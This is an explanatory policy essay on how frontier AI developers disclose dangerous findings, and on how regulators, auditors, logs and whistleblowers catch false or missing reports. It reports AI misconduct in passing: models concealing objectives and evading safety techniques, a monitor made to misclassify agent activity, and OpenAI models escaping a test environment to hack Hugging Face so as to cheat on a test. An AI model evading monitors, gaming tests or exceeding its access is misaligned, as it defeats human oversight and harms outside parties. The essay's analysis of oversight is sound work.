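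### Adding a confidential channel

Now suppose the developer can instead report in confidence to a smaller group of defenders, who cut the risk of an accident by 2 points instead of 3. Its return from doing so is 3.75 instead of 4, but the rival never sees the report. An advanced developer gives up 0.25 by choosing confidentiality and avoids an expected loss of $3x$, so it is indifferent between the two channels when

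$$x=\frac{0.25}{3}=8.33\%.$$

With the confidential channel, the rival accelerates after 8.33% of public warnings, down from 60.61% without it. If the rival accelerated more often than 8.33% of the time, every advanced developer would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from developers with no lead worth chasing, so the rival would have no reason to accelerate.

About a third of the advanced developers that report use the confidential channel. Public warnings have also become less risky to issue, so reporting rises in both groups and the accident probability falls by 0.1593 points instead of 0.0244. More than four fifths of this larger reduction comes from the public warnings, since there are more of them and they provoke less haste.

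These figures are calculated from numbers Ding chose for illustration and are not estimates of real risks. The accident probability in the example is 3.6% without any warnings, so even the larger reduction removes less than a twentieth of it.

Ding calculated the first three rows of the table. For comparison, the last two apply the same numbers to laws that require every developer with a dangerous finding to report it.

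| Who receives the finding | Advanced developers that report | Other developers that report | Public warnings after which the rival accelerates | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public, voluntarily, with $b$ at 4 | 18.18% | 28.28% | 60.61% | −0.0244 |
| The public, voluntarily, with $b$ at 7 | 33.33% | 50.00% | 100% | +0.0767 |
| The public or selected defenders, voluntarily | 31.25% | 32.64% | 8.33% | −0.1593 |
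| The public, by law | 100% | 100% | 100% | +0.2000 |
| Selected defenders, by law | 100% | 100% | None issued | −0.4000 |

Compulsory publication does worst because it removes the selection that made the rival hesitate. The rival knows that 70% of reporting developers are advanced, so it always accelerates. Compulsory confidential reporting does best if developers still run the same tests, but the duty to report may discourage them from doing so.

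### Changing the assumptions

In the model, a warning reveals progress only through the developer's decision to issue it. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview included benchmark results, so competitors learned about the system's abilities directly. If every warning revealed the developer's progress, the rival would always accelerate after a warning from an advanced developer and never after any other. With $b$ at 4, the share of advanced developers that report would fall to 8.3%, and the share of other developers that do would rise to 33.3%. The accident probability would fall by 0.048 points, about twice as much as when the rival has to guess. So openness about progress isn't necessarily worse, although each of the few warnings from advanced developers would do more harm than good.

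Ding also assumes that confidential reports never leak. In the example, only advanced developers use the confidential channel, so a rival that learned of such a report would know that the developer was advanced. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the report. With five recipients, the chance of a leak is about 10%, the rival accelerates after 18% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident probability shrinks from 0.159 points to 0.128. With twenty recipients, the chance of a leak is 33% and the reduction is only 0.063. That is still better than no confidential channel, but it is a reason to keep the list of recipients short unless additional recipients can greatly reduce the danger.

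The model assumes that both channels bring the developer the same outside reward. In practice, a company may report a danger partly for the good publicity, which a confidential report can't provide. If half of the 3.25 reward depended on publicity, no developer would use the confidential channel. A government that wants confidential reports may have to offer a reward that doesn't depend on publicity, such as legal protection.

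The rival's belief stays fixed only if there is a single break-even point. Ding shows that if rivals have different costs, a larger reward raises their belief slightly but still increases both warnings and acceleration. The result is less robust if the developer's lead is too large to overcome, because news of progress would then discourage the rival, and advanced developers would have a reason to warn more often than others.

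Some evidence suggests that developers react quickly to one another. Ding cites OpenAI's statement that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of an outside breakthrough, though those rumors were about mathematics rather than safety. OpenAI also expanded a program that gives cybersecurity defenders access to its models shortly after the Mythos announcement. Ding points out that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule, and that wider access for defenders isn't the kind of haste that adds danger in the model.

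### Warning defenders first

Besides protecting a developer's lead, secrecy can keep a dangerous finding from people who would misuse it until someone has reduced the danger. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for doing this, based on how security researchers handle software flaws. A developer, outside evaluator or government tester who finds a dangerous capability reports it to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator judges how serious the finding is and passes it to defenders who can act on it, and the public learns of it later.

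Which defenders should receive the information depends on the danger. If a model became much better at attacking power grids, the cybersecurity agency could verify the result and then work with the developer to find and repair the grids' weaknesses using the same model. If a biological design tool became more useful for making pathogens, companies that sell synthetic DNA could improve how they screen orders.

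O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and found several reasons companies hesitate to tell the government what they know. Officials might leak trade secrets or information that damages a company's reputation. Confirming a capability can itself be a crime, for instance if a tester gets a model to work out classified facts about nuclear weapons. Clear legal protection would address the risk of prosecution, but only good security can address the risk of leaks.

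Leaks would hurt overseers too. In Verrecchia's model, if confidential reporting lowered a developer's disclosure cost from 0.1 to 0.02, the share of safety scores that stay hidden would fall from 20% to 4%. A regulator that couldn't keep the reports secret would lose that advantage.

Coordinated disclosure works only for a limited time. O'Brien and colleagues explain that it prevents harm if attackers don't know about a capability or can't get a model that has it. Neither condition lasts, because training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper and other developers eventually catch up. The coordinator also needs enough expertise to recognize what is urgent. If the law is vague about what counts as a dangerous capability, companies that fear liability may report everything, which makes the findings that need attention harder to spot.

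The system is also less useful when outsiders have nothing to repair. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that if a model might escape its developer's control, the developer may be best placed to respond. A regulator with the necessary legal powers could still use the report to order a pause or an inspection, but a coordinator that mainly passes on warnings may not have those powers.

### Sharing with competitors

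Some confidential channels include the companies that Ding's model would exclude. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI use it to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing tests.

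This restriction may keep a competitor from using the details to build a better product, but it can't keep them from realizing that they have fallen behind. A developer that shares a new way around its safeguards reveals little about its progress, and the others may have the same weakness. Sharing a new capability reveals much more. Ding's model therefore suggests that members will share flaws and threats more readily than capabilities. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements in safety and security, but gives no examples.

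The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report to a regulator, which is consistent with what else is known about their incentives. It also argues that voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better than formal incident reporting does. Voluntary sharing would spare regulators many minor reports, but it would also let companies decide whether regulators hear about the events that give the earliest warning. The Forum's members have a stake in this choice because they would have to file the formal reports.

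### Investors and customers

A developer that sells shares to the public must tell investors about its main risks. Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on June 1, and the public version appeared on October 26. The regulator had nearly five months to ask questions before investors saw the document.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes unusually frank passages. Anthropic warned that misaligned behavior by the models it uses internally could undermine its safety research or introduce flaws into future models. It also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It added that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result." An overseer should pay attention to that admission because it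 weakens the company's reassurances elsewhere.

The length of the warnings is less informative. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Investors who lose money can sue if a prospectus left out a serious risk, and a company can add another paragraph of warnings at almost no expense. Any company, careful or not, therefore has reason to list every danger it can think of.

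Critics have also objected to what the filing emphasizes. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing says little about the risks to people other than investors. Any prospectus has this limitation, because harm to outsiders matters to shareholders mainly when it leads to lawsuits, regulation or lost sales, and shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, in which case victims would bear much of the loss.

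Customers can ask for the information they need to make their own decisions. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to demand extra contractual protections. A hospital could similarly refuse to sign a contract unless the developer agreed to disclose relevant test results, changes to safeguards and incidents at other hospitals. The hospital could then act on details that the developer would never publish.

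The confidentiality clause that made the developer willing to share those details would also prevent the hospital from warning other hospitals. Small customers usually have to accept standard terms, so they would learn nothing. A hospital also has little reason to negotiate for information about whether the model could help someone build a weapon, because the hospital would bear only a tiny part of the harm.

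### When only the government knows

One example of disclosure to governments alone involves AI companies' discoveries about encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had privately told them of discoveries affecting some encryption in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and gave no details. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. He wouldn't name the affected algorithms, and referred questions about why the details were secret to the NSA.

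Naming a weak algorithm would show attackers where to look, and many organizations need years to replace their encryption. But the secrecy was incomplete, because the NSA had also published a list of encryption methods that operators of sensitive government systems should remove. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) recounts that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, used this guidance to infer which algorithm the discovery might affect. Other experts passed on rumors. Skilled attackers can make the same inferences, and ordinary companies can't tell which rumors to believe. Soghoian worries that companies will take important systems down by rushing to upgrade.

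Soghoian also objects to the NSA's role, because the agency may already have known about these weaknesses and has its own interests. A spy agency can benefit from a flaw in other countries' encryption until someone repairs it. He cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including a "first look" at the findings for the agency. He understands that the outside experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke. None of this shows that the NSA has delayed a repair, and the agency publicly urged operators to move faster. But if it had delayed a repair, the people able to notice would have had strong reasons to keep quiet.

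That same week, Anthropic announced another cryptographic result, which it handled differently. Its model had found a theoretical attack on methods designed to resist quantum computers. The company showed the work to outside cryptographers and the US government, then published it, so other cryptographers could examine the result and explain that it didn't threaten systems in use. Publication was much safer in this case because attackers had nothing to exploit. Still, because outside experts saw the evidence before publication and were free to discuss it afterward, the public could hear from someone other than the company and the government.

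### Putting limits on secrecy

Since each channel leaves some overseers uninformed, a developer may need to send different versions of one finding through several of them.

| Channel | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Safeguards, changes to rules, and results that outsiders can check | Attackers and competitors read it too |
| Regulator only | Evidence for delaying or restricting a model | Outsiders can't check the regulator's judgment |
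| Vetted experts | Technical claims that the regulator can't assess alone | Experts may stay quiet to keep their access |
| Coordinated warning | Dangers that defenders can reduce before attackers learn of them | It does little if outsiders have nothing to repair |
| Contract terms | Details that a particular customer needs | Other customers and the public don't benefit |
| Securities filing | Dangers that could cost investors money | It covers harm to others only indirectly |

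A developer shouldn't be the only judge of which version the public gets, because it may want to withhold embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for deciding whether information is too hazardous to release. Publication doesn't guarantee an outside check. In Navaie's pilot sample of ten published papers on AI alignment, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but it suggests that overseers have to arrange outside checks.

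A second recipient with different interests would make it harder for the first to withhold a finding. Soghoian wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to replace the NSA as the government's voice on encryption, and wants cryptographers to receive briefings that they are free to discuss. A fixed date for releasing the details would also help, with extensions only if defenders can show that they need more time. Without a deadline, the recipient can always find a reason to wait, and the details may stay secret after other developers have made the same discovery and secrecy no longer serves its purpose.

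An overseer could also publish how many confidential reports it has received and their general subjects, so that the public knows the reports exist. It would have to leave out the companies' names, because in Ding's example sending a confidential report reveals that a company is advanced. Even if the overseer published only an industry-wide total, competitors might guess who sent a single report, since there are only a handful of frontier developers.

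## Making false and missing reports costly

A published count of confidential reports is only useful if developers file their reports and tell the truth in them. A developer that finds a problem can compare what it would gain by hiding it with what it would lose if someone found out. Let $G$ be the gain, such as the profit from releasing a model three months sooner. Let $F$ be the penalty, and $q$ the chance that the authorities discover the concealment and can prove it. Hiding doesn't pay if

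$$qF\ge G.$$

As with fines for broken promises, a 20% chance of a $1 million fine deters only concealment worth less than $200,000. At the same odds, deterring concealment worth $10 million would take a $50 million fine, and a $1 million fine wouldn't be enough even if discovery were certain.

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) surveys research on whether to catch more violators or punish each one more heavily. Heavier fines require no additional inspectors, but legislators limit them and companies can't pay more than they have. The chance of penalizing a false report depends on several steps. If a regulator examines half of all reports, notices the problem in 80% of the false ones it examines, and can prove its case half the time, that chance is 20%. Doubling the number of examinations would double it, but so would making every case provable, for example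 by requiring developers to keep their records.

The authorities may also be able to take back what the developer gained. In that case, the $1 million fine deters concealment worth up to $250,000 instead of $200,000. But they can confiscate profits more easily than a three-month lead over competitors.

### Which reports to check

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies contracts in which only one party knows how much it has, unless someone pays to verify it. The model helps explain why so many lenders use simple debt. Suppose an investor finances a project and only its owner sees the profit. If repayment depended only on the profit the owner reported, the owner would always report none. If the owner instead owes a fixed 40, the investor needs to check only when the owner claims to be unable to pay. The investor then pays for an inspection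 and takes whatever is there. An owner with a profit of 70 therefore pays the 40 and keeps 30, because a false claim would lead to an inspection and the loss of all 70.

The investor checks only the reports that an owner might want to fake. For a safety regulator, those are usually the reassuring reports. If a developer admits that its model is dangerous and accepts strict conditions, the regulator can normally accept the report without checking it. The regulator should check a score just below the threshold for those conditions. A regulator that investigated only the developers that reported problems would check the wrong reports and discourage developers from reporting problems.

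The regulator can deter false reassuring reports by checking only some of the reassuring reports it receives. If faking one is worth 10 to a developer and the penalty is 50, random checks on a fifth of them are enough, provided each check reliably exposes a false report. The regulator has to commit to that share in advance, or it will be tempted to stop checking once every developer is honest.

### Discounts for developers that report themselves

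A developer that hides a reportable incident expects to lose $200,000 if it faces a 20% chance of a $1 million fine. It won't report the incident if the fine for reporting is also $1 million, but it will if the regulator lowers that fine to $190,000. This discount hardly weakens the motive to prevent incidents, because the developer's expected fine falls only from $200,000 to $190,000.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identifies two advantages of self-reporting schemes. The authorities don't have to detect violators who report themselves, and those violators bear less risk because they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. For AI, the regulator would also learn of the incident while there may still be time to act.

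The fine may be a small part of what the developer fears. Let $L$ be the business and trust it loses when an incident becomes public, and $s$ the reduced fine. If the regulator publishes every incident it learns of, the developer reports itself when

$$s+L\le q(F+L),\quad\text{so}\quad s\le qF-(1-q)L.$$

A developer that would lose $5 million if an incident became public, and faces a 20% chance of discovery and a $1 million fine, would stay silent even if the regulator waived the whole fine for reporting. A full waiver would work only if the fine for concealment reached $20 million. Confidentiality would work without raising the fine. If the regulator keeps self-reported incidents secret but publishes the ones it discovers, silence has an expected cost of $1.2 million, which is more than the $1 million fine, so the developer would come forward even without a discount.

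The public would then hear less about incidents, so the regulator might delay publishing them instead of keeping them secret permanently. The discount also has to end once someone else has discovered the incident. Otherwise a developer could wait to see whether it had been caught before reporting.

### The Gujarat experiment

Regulators often rely on private auditors. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits by outside firms, which visit three times a year to measure pollution. Each plant originally chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study. Many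 auditors apparently weren't taking all the measurements.

Working with the state regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid every auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

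Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, and that 73% were just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. When the colleges repeated the measurements, they found 59% of the plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, the old system's auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. Under the new rules, that figure fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

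The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because accurate reports changed what a plant did only if a serious penalty was likely to follow. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over.

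Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each rule contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The size of the fall in pollution is less certain, because a few plants under the old rules had extreme readings. Capping those readings reduces the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The study lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors to plants at random across the state.

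The reforms did not solve the problem of missing reports. In both years, about 30% of the plants under the new rules filed no audit, which was not reliably different from the share under the old rules, even though the official penalty for not filing was closure and disconnection from water and electricity. Some of the plants that did not file may have been exempt or already closed. If a regulator punishes false reports but tolerates missing ones, the companies with the most to hide will not file.

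### Evaluators that depend on developers

The deterrence condition applies to auditors too. In Gujarat, random assignment removed most of what an auditor could gain by hiding a violation, because the plant could no longer reward the auditor with repeat business. Repeating the measurements made discovery more likely, and auditors who reported inaccurately stood to lose the accuracy bonus.

AI developers usually choose their own evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators depend on a developer for access to its next model, so they may feel pressure to soften their conclusions. Developers can also use confidential contracts to influence an evaluation's timing, scope and publication. Paying evaluators from a common pool would solve only part of the problem, because even evaluators funded by charities need access. The law would also have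 to guarantee that the assigned evaluator gets access. Illinois's frontier AI law, by contrast, requires large developers to hire their own auditor each year.

An industry levy, a fund run by the regulator or contributions from insurers could pay for the pool. Insurers have good reason to want accurate results because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they care only about the harm they cover. Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence on these funding options too limited to recommend one.

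Random assignment would also be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year and measured pollution by standard methods. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Of two of the best-known nonprofits, METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had roughly 15 to 20. Even if only two or three teams are qualified for a job, a random draw keeps the developer from choosing the most lenient one. The assignment should probably last several years, because a new team needs time to learn a developer's systems. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the first team's tests on the same version of the model.

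Several other methods could improve the chance of discovery:

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Differences between a company's claims and its practices | Changes after the audit, and evidence the company withholds | Fees and scarce experts |
| Embedded assessors | Weaknesses in live systems, and gaps in the evidence the company provides | Activity outside the agreed scope | Vetting, supervision and the risk of leaks |
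| Access to test logs | Unreported runs and thresholds that moved | Tests that nobody ran or that were too weak | Secure storage and technical staff |
| Whistleblower protection | Deliberate concealment | Problems that no employee knows about | Leaked secrets and mistaken complaints |

### Independent audits

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They propose four *AI Assurance Levels* for how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and take less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither level 3 nor level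 4 is feasible yet.

A level-1 audit is therefore useful for catching mistakes but weak protection against a company determined to mislead. An overseer should ask for an audit's level before relying on its conclusion, just as it would ask how many test runs a published score came from. It should also ask for the audit's date, since a change to the model can make the conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits list their assumptions and expire automatically when one stops being true.

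If auditing becomes compulsory before there are enough auditors, companies may get hurried audits that merely fill in a checklist. To prevent this, the paper proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, similar to the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, so they would benefit from greater demand for audits. They also know from experience how much developers control access.

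### Assessors inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as the employees who do similar work. The evaluators would normally work in the developer's offices, as inspectors do in banking and nuclear power.

METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring system, in March 2026, was the first such assessment. Among other weaknesses, METR found that changing a single software setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, so the monitor was much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider testing the model through its public interface would have had little chance of finding it.

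In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. The investigators could ask how OpenAI had assembled its data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first was inadequate. But they couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too much material to analyze themselves, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

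These pilots show that embedded assessors can find real faults, but provide only weak evidence that assessors would catch deliberate concealment. Both companies had agreed to the visits, which were short and covered only a small part of each company's activity. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has committed to an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers if a removal affected the conclusions.

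Developers worry that assessors may leak trade secrets and that a court may demand the assessors' notes in a lawsuit. For example, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Companies can avoid these risks by refusing voluntary assessments, which is an argument for making assessments compulsory. Charnock and colleagues suggest several protections, including supervised access and a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor.

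An exit clause could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes its findings. This would undermine the whole arrangement, because the developer could withdraw whenever the findings were bad. If companies won't participate without such a clause, the evaluator should at least be free to announce that a developer has used it.

Working closely with a company for a long time may also make assessors less critical. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating assessors would help, though each new one would have to learn the systems.

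### Access to test logs

If regulators had direct access to the test logs instead of summaries, they could see whether a developer had run a test twenty times and reported one result. A dishonest developer could also leave runs out of the log, but each run uses computing power, which leaves a trace in other records. If a regulator checked a random fifth of the testing jobs in those records against the log, a developer that left out one run would have a 20% chance of being caught, and one that left out ten would have an 89% chance. Developers could also deposit a cryptographic hash of each log entry as they make it, so that regulators could detect any later changes.

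A regulator won't have time to examine everything, and developers will notice what it examines. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an auditor that sees statistics about several kinds of harm, with random noise added to protect the people in the data. In this model, the developer puts more effort into preventing the harms that the auditor sees most clearly.

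In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, there are three kinds of harm, and society cares three times as much about the first as about each of the others. If the auditor divides its attention equally, the developer reduces each harm by about 16%. If the auditor concentrates on the first, the developer reduces that harm by 31% but each of the others by only 5%. With the first harm counted three times, concentrating raises the total reduction from 16% to 21%. They also show that dividing attention in proportion to harm isn't always best. Their numbers are illustrative, but a regulator that always examined the biology tests and never the hacking tests should expect the hacking tests to get worse.

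### Whistleblowers

Employees may know that a report is false even if the records look complete. If ten people know about a concealed result and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the overall chance rises to 40%, but if the law protects only three of the ten, it rises to 26%. These figures assume that each person decides independently. Colleagues often influence one another, so the real numbers could be quite different.

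California's frontier AI law added whistleblower protections for employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees the same problem has to rely on more general laws. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. A developer can also respond to narrow protection by telling fewer protected employees about a problem.

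General whistleblower laws also have a gap. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* describes a June 2024 open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They also said that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous hotline and other internal channels, and that unauthorized disclosures could help malicious actors.

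Reporting duties have narrowed this gap, since concealing what a company must report by law is itself illegal. But an employee who thinks a truthful report describes an unacceptable risk may still have no protection. The letter's signatories accepted that employees should first raise concerns confidentially with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, if an adequate process for doing so existed. Such a process would reduce the danger of leaks, but it would need staff who could investigate technical complaints, some of which would be mistaken.

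### Making developers bet on their own compliance

Audits, logs and whistleblowers expose false reports. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which noncompliant developers would choose to stay out of the market. Each developer pays an entry fee and picks a license from a menu. The license specifies how much the developer may earn for each possible test result, up to a cap. The regulator designs the menu so that a compliant developer can expect to profit under at least one license, while a noncompliant developer can't expect to recover its fee under any.

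For example, 95% of safe models and 30% of risky ones pass the safety test from the first section. Suppose the fee is 15, and the license lets a developer earn 50 if its model passes and nothing if it fails. A developer with a risky model expects to earn 0.3 × 50 = 15, which only covers the fee, so it has no reason to enter. A developer with a safe model expects to earn 47.5, which is more than the fee. If the license allowed earnings of 100, the developer with a risky model would expect to earn 30 and would enter.

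Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only if every random mixture of noncompliant models is noncompliant and the set of noncompliant results includes its own boundary. Suppose a rule requires a service to refuse at least 75% of dangerous requests in biology and 75% in hacking. Model A refuses 100% in biology and 60% in hacking, and model B does the reverse, so both break the rule. But a company that sends each request to A or B with equal probability refuses 80% in both subjects and complies. Under any license, the mixture's expected earnings are the average of what A and B would earn. If neither A nor B can recover the fee, the mixture can't either, so no menu can keep out A and B but admit the mixture.

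Singh and colleagues treat the mixture as a way to get around the rule without improving either model. But customers would get a service that refuses 80% of dangerous requests in each subject, so a regulator might not object. Either way, the result is a problem for safety laws, which often list separate requirements. The regulator could instead require an average of at least 85% across the two subjects. A, B and the mixture would all fail because they average 80%, but a model that refused 100% in biology and only 70% in hacking would now pass.

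The proposal assumes that the regulator can observe only a model's outputs, that developers know how their models will perform, and that they enter only if they expect to profit. In one experiment with software that classifies bird photographs, the noncompliant model did not recover a fee of 15, while the compliant one reached the cap of 250. These assumptions fit frontier developers less well. A developer may be wrong about its model's safety or accept a loss to stay ahead of its rivals. The model may also behave differently during the test.

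The scheme can be expensive for honest developers too. In the example with the safety test, 5% of safe models fail by bad luck, and their developers lose the fee. The license also has no effect on a model that a company uses only internally, because the company earns nothing from selling it.

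## Testing the laws in force against the incidents of 2026

Limiting what a developer can earn from a model doesn't affect models it only tests or uses internally. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. California law already required developers to report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois had passed similar laws. As written, none of the three would clearly have required OpenAI to report the attack.

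### Three state laws and a European code

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties fall on large developers, meaning those with over $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Every covered developer must report what the law calls *critical safety incidents*.

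New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final amendments brought it closer to California's law, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), repeats California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. So does Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on the same day, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

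The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code. Signing is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. The code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk," and the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
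|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same as California | Signatories with systemic-risk models |
| Which incidents developers report | Deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophes; some deception by models | The same | The same | Serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches |
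| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who checks | The agency reviews reports | The agency reviews reports | The agency, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | European AI Office, plus outside evaluators in many cases |
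| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California and New York require both large and smaller developers of frontier models to report incidents, but the penalties apply only to the large ones.

The state reports aren't meant for the public. California and New York exempt them from open-records requests, and all three states will publish only anonymized totals, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The reports may not contain much, either. California asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

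The states differ more in how they would discover a missing report. Only Illinois requires independent audits, and New York's law doesn't protect whistleblowers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face on July 21. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that, according to the company, its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that two models took part, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal test.

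The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* later alleged that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the weeks before. It also cites OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. No court has yet examined these details.

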